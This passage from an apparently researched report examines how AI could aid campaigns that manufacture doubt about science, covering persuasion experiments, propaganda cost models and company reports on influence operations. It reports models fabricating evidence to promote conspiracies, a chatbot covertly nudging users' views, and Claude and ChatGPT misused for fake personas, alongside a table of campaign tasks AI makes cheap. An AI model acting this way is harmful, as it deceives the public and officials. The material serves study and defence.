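| All seven studies, once each | +2 | 69% |
| Ordinary studies once, unlucky ones twice | −4 | 16% |
| Ordinary studies once, unlucky ones five times | −22 | about 1 in 7,500 |

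Hearing each unlucky study twice is enough to turn a correct belief into an incorrect one. The original model includes a mild form of this double-counting, because a policymaker can receive the same result from both a scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues kept it deliberately because repetition makes evidence more influential in real life. When they removed it, the overall pattern stayed the same, but the propagandist became less persuasive, especially to policymakers who listened to many scientists.

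Real officials are unlikely to count one study as five if all five versions cite it by name. Summaries that change the wording and leave out the citation are harder to trace to a single source. Officials can also use AI to find all the studies on a question and group the repeats, which is the remedy that follows from the model. Whether AI helps or hurts here therefore depends a lot on who makes the effort to use it.

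### Do people allow for how evidence was chosen?

People may do even worse than the model's policymakers. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether people can ignore an unrepresentative comment when they have enough information to do so. False balance means giving two sides similar prominence when most of the evidence or expertise is on one side.

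In the main experiment, 393 Americans recruited online each read about one of four economic questions that a panel of leading economists had answered. The panel largely agreed on two of them. For example, 93% accepted that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, and only 2% disagreed. The panel was split on the other two, which were about robots and the minimum wage. Every participant saw the exact percentages, and some also saw two short comments, one labelled as from an economist who agreed and the other as from one who disagreed.

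Participants who read the comments perceived noticeably less agreement on the questions where the economists nearly all agreed, even though they already knew how the whole panel had voted. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the questions that divided the panel, the comments had little effect.

Koehler had found something similar with film reviews. Participants estimated films' overall scores from a count of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Adding an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst made them less able to tell acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations when people could skim the excerpts, and nearly twice that when they had to rate each excerpt first. These effects are modest, but people in the experiments had a precise count of expert opinion, which newspaper readers rarely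 get. A vivid quotation in an article without such a count would probably distort readers' judgement more.

Northwestern University (2022) reported a study in which false balance in climate coverage also led people to doubt the scientific consensus. It reported the same effect whatever the source of the contrarian view, but people gave climate change deniers less weight after reading a statement about the broader agreement among experts. So a count or a statement of consensus seems to reduce the harm without removing it.

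Scientific dissent may reduce support for a policy even when no expert is quoted. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, gave 1,000 Americans different accounts of scientists' certainty about an environmental problem. Hearing of even a small dissenting minority reduced support for dealing with the problem, whatever the respondents' socioeconomic background. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate.

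Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume scientists almost all agree until someone tells them otherwise. If so, a campaign gains a lot from the first few dissenters, and scientists gain little from raising agreement from, say, 90% to 95%. This seems plausible for a problem people haven't heard much about. It fits climate change less well. People have heard from climate dissenters for decades, and PsyPost points out that many, particularly Americans, already underestimate how much climate scientists agree.

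### How one voice can sound like many

Front groups and form letters are meant to make an opinion look popular. They can do this by adding supporters, but *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) found that an opinion can also seem more popular when the same person repeats it.

In their first experiment, 177 students read comments from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land. Students who read one favourable comment from one man guessed that 57% of the state's homeowners supported the idea. Those who read three favourable comments from the same man guessed 66%, and those who read one from each of three men guessed 72%.

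Weaver and colleagues write that one person repeating an opinion three times was on average 90% as influential as three people expressing it once each. This figure overstates the effect of repetition. It seems to compare the final guesses, which were 66% for one person repeating the opinion and 72% for three people (66 is about 90% of 72), but students who read a single comment already guessed 57%. Repetition added nine points and two extra people added 15, so repetition had a little over half the effect of the extra people on this measure. A campaign would gain roughly the remaining six points by putting different names on the comments.

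The likely explanation is familiarity. An opinion that comes to mind easily feels like one we've heard often, and we usually hear an opinion often because many people hold it. But people don't keep good track of why an opinion feels familiar. In another experiment, 305 students read an email from a member of a fictitious Belgian party, and some saw two identical copies of it further down the page, in what looked like a software glitch. The copies raised the students' estimates of support within the party from 38% to 44%. The effect remained among students who correctly reported that the copies were identical and that there was one author.

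People who already know a group's views are less likely to be swayed when one member repeats an opinion, but this protection may wear off quickly. When students read that a Republican wanted the party to moderate its position on abortion, repetition made no difference because they already had an idea of what Republicans thought. Princeton students knew that most of their classmates opposed setting up law or business schools there, and three comments in favour from one student did not initially change their estimates of classmates' support. After the students spent about five minutes on an unrelated science article, the repeated comments did raise the estimates, from 3.6 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. Presumably they remembered the opinion better than who had expressed it.

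Weaver and colleagues mostly measured beliefs about other people's opinions rather than persuasion. They cite a 1981 experiment in which students who heard one classmate make three arguments for compulsory exams were no more persuaded than students who heard a single argument. But a regulator often needs to know what other people think. In one of the 2007 experiments, 60 students imagined being consultants to the music company Napster, which was deciding whether to hire its next chief executive from outside. They were more likely to recommend an outside hire if one employee had argued for it three times rather than once. Three comments from one employee had exactly the same average effect on the recommendation as comments from three employees.

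### Why a campaign can win without changing many minds

Most of these experiments used topics on which people had weak opinions or none, such as open land in New Jersey, so they don't show that a few dissenters can turn the public against climate policy. Koehler didn't test topics on which people have strong views, and points out that people with such views may find it easier to dismiss an expert they disagree with, especially one in a small minority.

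Beliefs about experts also change more easily than people's own attitudes. In an experiment with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change corrected people's estimates of expert agreement by about half a standard deviation. It changed their own beliefs about climate change by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and had no direct effect on their support for public action. Because the message was meant to reduce doubt, the result is only indirect evidence about messages meant to increase it. Still, it would be surprising if those messages changed people's attitudes much more easily.

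A campaign for delay can succeed without persuading a majority if it creates enough opposition in the right places to stop a decision. Cologna and colleagues (2024) argue in *PLOS Climate* that although most people worldwide trust climate scientists, a small sceptical minority, such as conservatives in the United States, can lead to inaction. The rules of the US Senate have long allowed a minority party to block most bills, so a campaign that keeps one party's voters doubtful may help its sponsor more than one that shifts national opinion by a percentage point or two.

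Officials are also vulnerable because they usually need more confidence to act than to wait. Imagine a regulator who starts out 25% confident that a chemical ban is justified and will act at 95%. Under the same formula as before, the regulator reaches 95% in five years if one ordinary ten-trial study arrives each year. If a trade association also forwards one extra unlucky study after every second year, the regulator still reaches the right conclusion, but it takes eight years, and the company sells the chemical for three more years.

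The journalists in Weatherall and colleagues' model have much the same effect without meaning to. Policymakers get all their information from a journalist who shares one result for each side in every round. A broadcaster might have done the same under the Fairness Doctrine, the US rule that required balanced coverage of controversial subjects from 1949 to 1987. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, because an average favourable result is stronger than an average unfavourable one. But they moved much more slowly than when the journalist shared everything, and balanced reporting did not give them better beliefs than full reporting under any of the settings.

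The experiments mainly tested students and paid online participants, so it is harder to establish whether real officials behave like this. There is some historical support, since Philip Morris's "sand in the gears" tactics delayed the Environmental Protection Agency's report on secondhand smoke but didn't stop it.

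## How persuasive is AI-written argument on contested science?

The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model only forwards other people's studies, whereas an LLM can also argue and answer a reader's objections as they come up. In experiments, one conversation with an LLM typically shifts people's views on a policy by around ten points out of 100. But most of these experiments tested political opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about contested science.

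The largest set of experiments comes from Kobi Hackenburg's British team, whose study was published in *Science* in December 2025 and supplied the earlier example of a persuasion effect. Its three experiments involved 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points relative to the control group. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) lists climate change among the topics, alongside mortgage rates and public sector pay, but participants rated policies, not the evidence for warming.

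In the *Science* study, post-training increased persuasiveness more than model size or tailoring arguments to the individual, the two factors people often worry about most. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, while telling a model to argue with facts and evidence raised it by 27%. The team estimated that a tenfold increase in scale would add only about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, which the team attributes to OpenAI's post-training. Tailoring helped less than any of these.

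In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. People running a doubt campaign therefore probably lose little if they know nothing about their readers.

Studies disagree about how much the conversation itself adds to persuasion. The *Science* study found that talking to an LLM moved people significantly more than reading a single AI-written message, while Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from interaction. The *Science* study probably deserves more weight because it was very large and included newer models. If it is right, the main figures from chatbot experiments overstate how much a campaign can persuade people with single messages such as op-eds, letters and public comments.

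*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, in which AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on attitudes. Because of its age, it is weak evidence about current models.

### Voters and campaign adverts

A companion study in *Nature* tested chatbots during election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). According to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is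 roughly four times the effect of adverts that researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

In Canada and Poland, the same approach moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before 2024, which may explain the difference from the American results. If so, people would be easier to persuade about an obscure chemical than about a famous politician. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the American chatbots seldom changed how anyone planned to vote, but made people feel a little warmer towards the other candidate.

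The comparison with adverts is weak because the adverts were tested in other studies, with other participants. To address this, Chen and colleagues tested LLMs and a campaign video in the same experiment in August 2025, and the LLMs were more persuasive on tuition for illegal immigrants. They had planned the same test for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so they took the video's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two samples. On that basis, the video raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 5.9 percentage points and the LLMs by 13.6.

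Even where both treatments worked, people spent more time with the chatbot than with the video. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation took seven turns and contained over 600 words from the chatbot. The extra time may account for some of the LLMs' advantage.

Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in November 2025, in which each model argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed support by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error on these pooled figures are wide, but Claude came first and Grok last on both issues. All four models are about a year old or older, so the ranking may no longer hold.

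### Can skilled humans do better?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, looked for people who could out-persuade an LLM. They recruited ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a later round, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

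| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately, and no estimate exceeded the AI's average. In a fundraising test, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

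These contests all took place in text between strangers, which suits an LLM. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from friends or doctors can be unusually effective because of the existing relationship. An anonymous conversation also leaves out professional standing, which was much of what the tobacco industry paid its scientists for.

### Persuasion by volume

Both of Hackenburg's teams think LLMs persuade by supplying a lot of information quickly. In the *Science* study, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between experimental conditions. In the later study, debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second.

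Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write short replies at a debater's pace. It went from about 37 claims per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This is good evidence that volume matters, because the researchers assigned the restrictions at random. But the restrictions changed the length and speed of the replies as well as the number of claims, so the experiment can't show that the drop in claims alone removed the advantage.

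Results from Chen and colleagues complicate this explanation. When they told models to rely on information, Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. They also rated thousands of conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Explicit sources and numbers had no clear association with opinion change, while urging people to take concrete action had a strong one. These are only correlations, since a chatbot may call for action once somebody already seems receptive. The difference between the models is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, so asking for more facts seems to make some models more persuasive and others less.

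AI-written arguments that contain more factual claims also tend to be less accurate. The *Science* team used a search-enabled LLM to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The LLM rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

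The team also estimated what would happen if someone combined all the most persuasive settings:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

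The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the team told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand told Science News that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts will run out of sound ones and start adding weaker ones, which would make the errors a by-product of supplying as many facts as possible.

This is not very reassuring, because readers can't filter out the errors. In the debater study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A careless advocate can therefore keep arguing after the good evidence runs out, when a careful one would have to stop, without losing credibility with the audience.

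### Does truth have an advantage?

If people can't spot false claims, a false conclusion might be as easy to argue for as a true one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that governments spray chemicals from aircraft to control people. An LLM then argued either for or against the theory. The study had no control group, because in earlier experiments people who discussed something unrelated showed essentially no change in belief. The results are therefore changes in belief from before the conversation to after it.

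The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the conspiracy and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects was not statistically significant. The ordinary version, with safeguards, argued for conspiracies almost every time the researchers asked and raised belief by 11.9 points. People also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted a conspiracy, and said it gave them more new information.

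On average, debunking was no more persuasive than arguing for the theory, but it produced more of the very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A second AI conversation that rebutted the false claims straight afterwards lowered belief to about six points below where it had started.

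Costello and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in conspiracies by just 4.6 points when arguing for them, while its debunking stayed about as effective as before. The smaller increase came partly from conversations in which the model presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Such an instruction protects the public only if whoever runs the model wants accuracy, which a doubt campaigner may not.

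GPT-4o was already an old model, so the researchers ran the last experiment on four models that were then at the frontier. They allowed all four to invent evidence.

| Model asked to promote a conspiracy | Change in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

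GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy instead of following the instruction. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such requests, but the other three developers hadn't done so. Among the three models that complied, the one with the smallest share of false claims had the largest effect, which fits the finding that false claims aren't what persuades people.

An LLM can also mislead with true statements. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in Costello and colleagues' first three experiments. The model picked suggestive facts and left out the context, much as Weatherall and colleagues' propagandist shares only the studies that by chance point the wrong way. A fact-checker could check every sentence of such a conversation and find little wrong. Danry and colleagues, cited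 in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), similarly found that deliberately misleading AI explanations can persuade people more than accurate ones.

Debunking a conspiracy theory changed what people would say in public much more than promoting it did. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22. When Claude and Grok promoted the theory, each raised the share who would post in favour by about nine points, and neither increase was statistically significant.

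People may be more careful about a doubtful claim when their name is attached to it. This caution would hinder a campaign that relies on the people it persuades to spread its message. It would matter less to the tobacco and coal campaigns, which supplied their own letters and spokespeople.

The experiments on climate and vaccines that Costello and colleagues cite used LLMs to reduce scepticism, so the conspiracy results have to stand in for attempts to increase scepticism about science. These results could overstate the danger, since the participants had chosen theories they already found half-believable. They could also understate it, because an automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of those theories as false, whereas a doubt campaign usually works with real gaps in the evidence and would need to invent much less. A doubt campaign also only has to convince people that the question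 is still open, which is presumably easier than convincing them that a conspiracy theory is true.

### What happens outside a paid survey

Almost everyone in these experiments was paid to sit through a long argument. In the debater study, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested LLM persuasion during ordinary use.

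Researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

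Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, this works out to a shift of 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The models could persuade people about basic income, but they rarely got the opportunity. In a separate survey experiment, the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in one conversation. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to the service that steered people towards economics.

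But the rarity of the messages doesn't fully explain their weak effect. For people who received at least one persuasive message because of the experiment, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received its arguments more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. The messages were probably too short, as the sentences about basic income typically totalled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. Even so, some people noticed them, rated the service as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

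This experiment simulates a company secretly changing its own chatbot's instructions, which few campaigners trying to spread doubt could do. It also tested only one, restrained set of instructions, without the post-training that makes models more persuasive. But a brief aside in a conversation about something else is more like a social media post than a 14-minute debate is, so the results suggest that such posts would have small effects.

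Researchers at the University of Zurich tried a more natural setting. They posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, without the users' knowledge or consent. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in 2025 and complained, the researchers decided not to publish the results. Early figures that circulated at the time suggested the comments were very persuasive, but they are weak evidence without a published study. The forum's visitors have also asked for counterarguments, unlike most people scrolling through a feed.

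The effects of even a long conversation mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable level. In the *Nature* study, about a third of the shift remained after some weeks, according to PsyPost. A doubt campaign would have to keep repeating itself to hold public opinion for years, but not to hold it until a vote next month.

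A campaign's effect depends even more on how many people it reaches. If it got 1% of the public into a conversation that moved each person's opinion by ten points, average opinion would move by a tenth of a point.

A campaign might get more from persuading a few people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMs got participants to sign real petitions and donate money. But it found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated, and the strategy that worked best for changing opinions was worse at prompting action than all eight strategies designed to do so. The fact-heavy style that changes opinions may therefore be the wrong one for recruiting people to write letters.

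Regulators' staff read long, detailed objections as part of their job, so a campaign doesn't have to win their attention as it does a voter's. If volume is what persuades, this could make them more exposed than the public. But they also know the subject. In the debater study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points rather than 7.0, although those people were still members of the public answering a survey.

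## What does AI make cheaper, and what remains expensive?

An LLM can be more persuasive than paid human persuaders in a text conversation, but a campaign also has to pay for checking drafts, keeping accounts running and distributing the material. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much a propagandist would save on the writing alone.

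### The price of a post

Musser starts with the cost of writing social media posts by hand. If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w/L. Job adverts and press reports about Russian troll farms suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour.

With an LLM, the same worker reviews drafts instead of writing them. The cost then depends on three more numbers: how many times faster it is to generate and review a draft than to write a post (α), the price of running the model for one draft (IC), and the share of drafts that are usable (p). Each usable post costs:

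(w / (α × L) + IC) / p

The division by p is there because the worker also spends time on drafts that nobody can use.

At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a worker earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, so a post written by a person costs about 36 cents. Reviewing a model's draft is six times as fast as writing a post, so it costs about 6 cents in wages, and generating the draft costs 1 cent. If three in four drafts are usable, each usable post costs 7 cents divided by 0.75, or a little over 9 cents.

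Models have become cheaper since 2023. The rows with a free model show the largest effect that any fall in price could have.

| Campaign of ten million posts | Cost per post | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 36.5 cents | $3.65 million |
| LLM at Musser's 2023 price, with human review | 9.4 cents | $0.94 million |
| Free LLM, with human review | 8.1 cents | $0.81 million |
| Free LLM, with human review, every draft usable | 6.1 cents | $0.61 million |
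| LLM at Musser's 2023 price, no review | 1 cent | $0.10 million |

Musser drew the inputs at random 10,000 times instead of using midpoints, and got an average saving of about $3 million, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. The LLM starts to save money once roughly a quarter of its drafts are usable.

Making the model free saves only another $130,000 or so, because most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's wages. Firing the reviewer saves far more, but Musser thought few operators would do that with the models of 2023, except in campaigns meant only to distract people, where the quality of each post doesn't matter.

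If the model is free, a reviewed post costs 1/(α × p) as much as a handwritten one, which is 22% here. This ratio doesn't depend on the writer's wage, so it is the same for a troll farm and a Washington public relations firm. But the firm would probably save less in practice, since a letter to a medical journal needs more careful checking than a tweet.

AI companies can make their models more expensive to misuse by monitoring for propagandists and banning their accounts, which take time to replace. The added cost is limited when propagandists can switch to a free, downloadable model that is nearly as good. If 75% of the company model's drafts are usable, compared with 70% of the free model's, Musser estimates that monitoring can add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts before the propagandist switches.

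These figures leave out the cost of the accounts used to post the content, and Musser notes that maintaining a large stock of accounts often costs more than producing the content. If an operation spends a tenth of its budget on writing, cutting that expense by 78% lowers the total by only about 8%.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the output of DCWeekly.org, a Russian-backed propaganda site, before and after it adopted AI tools. The study examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site had doubled its output, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the articles remained as credible and persuasive to readers as before.

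This evidence is better than a cost model because it comes from a working operation. It suggests that a large share of the AI-assisted articles were usable. But the operators may have been expanding anyway, so a before-and-after comparison can't establish how much of the growth came from AI. Doubling the number of articles will double their effect only if the total number of readings also doubles.

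### What operators use AI for

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two operations whose accounts OpenAI banned in October 2026. The Russian operation ran a front group in Latin America called the Social Research Center. It recruited local people to do the centre's research, apparently without telling them who they were working for, and they seem to have produced much of what the centre published.

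The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, but they mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Operatives also impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda, as Lautman (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*.

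Some of the Russian claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI had never disrupted an operation at that level.

The Iranian operators offered editors articles under the names of seven journalists they had invented. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write the pitches, and to produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments got few likes, views or replies. Roughly a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. Follower counts don't measure readership, but the articles had a much better chance of being read because an established outlet had accepted them.

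OpenAI judged that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described nine influence operations that used its model, Claude. In one, a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and used more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them. Hardly any real people responded. The operations with the widest reach used state media, including a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast pro-Russian material every day.

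The person running the radio operation also used Claude to draft employment contracts and job descriptions, score the staff's articles for political loyalty, and recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. Iranian propagandists used it to write manuals and plans that Anthropic thinks would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. Musser's model doesn't include savings of this kind. A doubt campaign that cut staff this way would also have fewer employees who might leak its files.

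AI did less to solve the shortage of credible experts. The International Burke Institute was apparently the centre of another Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in 2026. Its operators had AI that could write research papers, but they still listed at least three real current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. Much of the research on its website appears to be copied, according to CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, while ChatGPT wrote social media posts.

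These reports probably understate what AI can do for a campaign. The companies see only activity on their own services, which a capable operator can avoid by running a downloaded model. They also often ban operators before an audience has had time to form. The reports cover deceptive political operations, most of them linked to governments. A trade association that used an LLM to draft objections under its own name would break no rule and wouldn't appear in them.

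### Can AI run the supporters as well?

In most of these operations, people still directed each step. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect groups of AI agents to take over much more of the work. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. Under their definition, the agents also adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

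Influence operations already use AI to run large numbers of fake accounts. One operation that Anthropic exposed ran more than 100 political personas and kept a structured record of each one's activity and views, so that the persona stayed consistent across platforms and languages (Software Plaza, *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas*). A Turkish company used Claude to build a platform for Malaysian politics with about 1,000 fake accounts. The software made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and regularly changed their IP addresses. Its dashboards recorded millions of views for one official, but those numbers came from the operator's own tools, and Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had reached authentic communities.

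Guests on a Lawfare podcast discussed leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, which describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that builds psychological profiles and generates durable personas. The documents are weak evidence that the system works, because they are the company's own description of its product.

Operators can already maintain many consistent identities, but nobody has yet shown a swarm of AI agents that runs largely by itself, learns from people's reactions and changes what a community believes. Schroeder and colleagues call their accounts of the harms "conditional claims". The more dramatic possibilities, such as agents running millions of small experiments to find the best wording, are forecasts.

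In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the operation shows the limits of human staff, who are slow and expensive and can't test many approaches. But it could also count against their argument, because more productive staff wouldn't have helped much if most people had no interest in the material.

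### The case that distribution is the bottleneck

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded* that lack of interest, rather than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. Extra supply would matter only if misinformation were scarce or people wanted more than they could find, and neither seems true. Misinformation is already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user consumes very little. A small group of very active users, typically strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, consumes most of it.

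They add that people have limited attention, so most new material will go unseen however good it is. Better writing also helps reliable news. People see so much more reliable content than misleading content that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance towards misinformation. They think the cost of reaching people matters more than the cost of writing to them.

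Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, made a similar point in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), saying that without a credible way to get content in front of people, "you're going to struggle". The later cases mostly support this. The fake news sites and batches of comments attracted little attention, while the operations with a radio station or a willing editor did better.

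The argument has some gaps. Simon and colleagues relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and they set aside chatbots that befriend people before misleading them, which they considered entirely speculative in 2023. Swarms depend on AI making distribution easy too. Their agents would join communities, win followers and like each other's posts until a platform's ranking system promotes them. If that works, distribution will no longer be the bottleneck, but the operations exposed so far suggest that it is still hard.

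Some of the people doubt campaigns target, such as a regulator's staff, don't choose what to read. OSHA received 115,000 comments on its workplace smoking rule. At the 2023 GPT-4 price that Musser quotes, an LLM could have written that many different comments of about 300 words each for under $3,000. A campaign meant only to use up an agency's time can also tolerate many bad comments, which is close to the situation in which Musser thought operators could do without human review. The campaign would still need names to put on the comments, and officials may give repetitive objections little weight.

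Other AI systems are also an audience of this kind. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign that its operators are writing for the software that collects training text for LLMs. A campaign could try to plant doubts about a chemical in the same way, so that people would meet them in a chatbot's answers. Evidence that somebody is trying this does not show that it works reliably.

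### Which campaign tasks are now cheap?

For the five tasks of a doubt campaign, the savings are very uneven.

| Task | Now cheap | Still expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Make the arguments | Drafts in any style or language | Careful review, where a mistake would be costly |
| Make them look scientific | The format of a paper or a research institute | The cooperation of a real expert |
| Invent supporters | Biographies, photographs and consistent opinions | Accounts that survive a platform's checks |
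| Deliver the material | Filling an inbox that is open to everyone | Finding an audience on social media |
| Reach a decision-maker | Briefings, speeches and testimony | Access, and people willing to appear in person |

Someone used Claude to ghostwrite testimony for a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, but a person still had to deliver it.

C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, also said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for "a lot more firms" to sell influence campaigns.

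## Have public consultations already been flooded with synthetic opposition?

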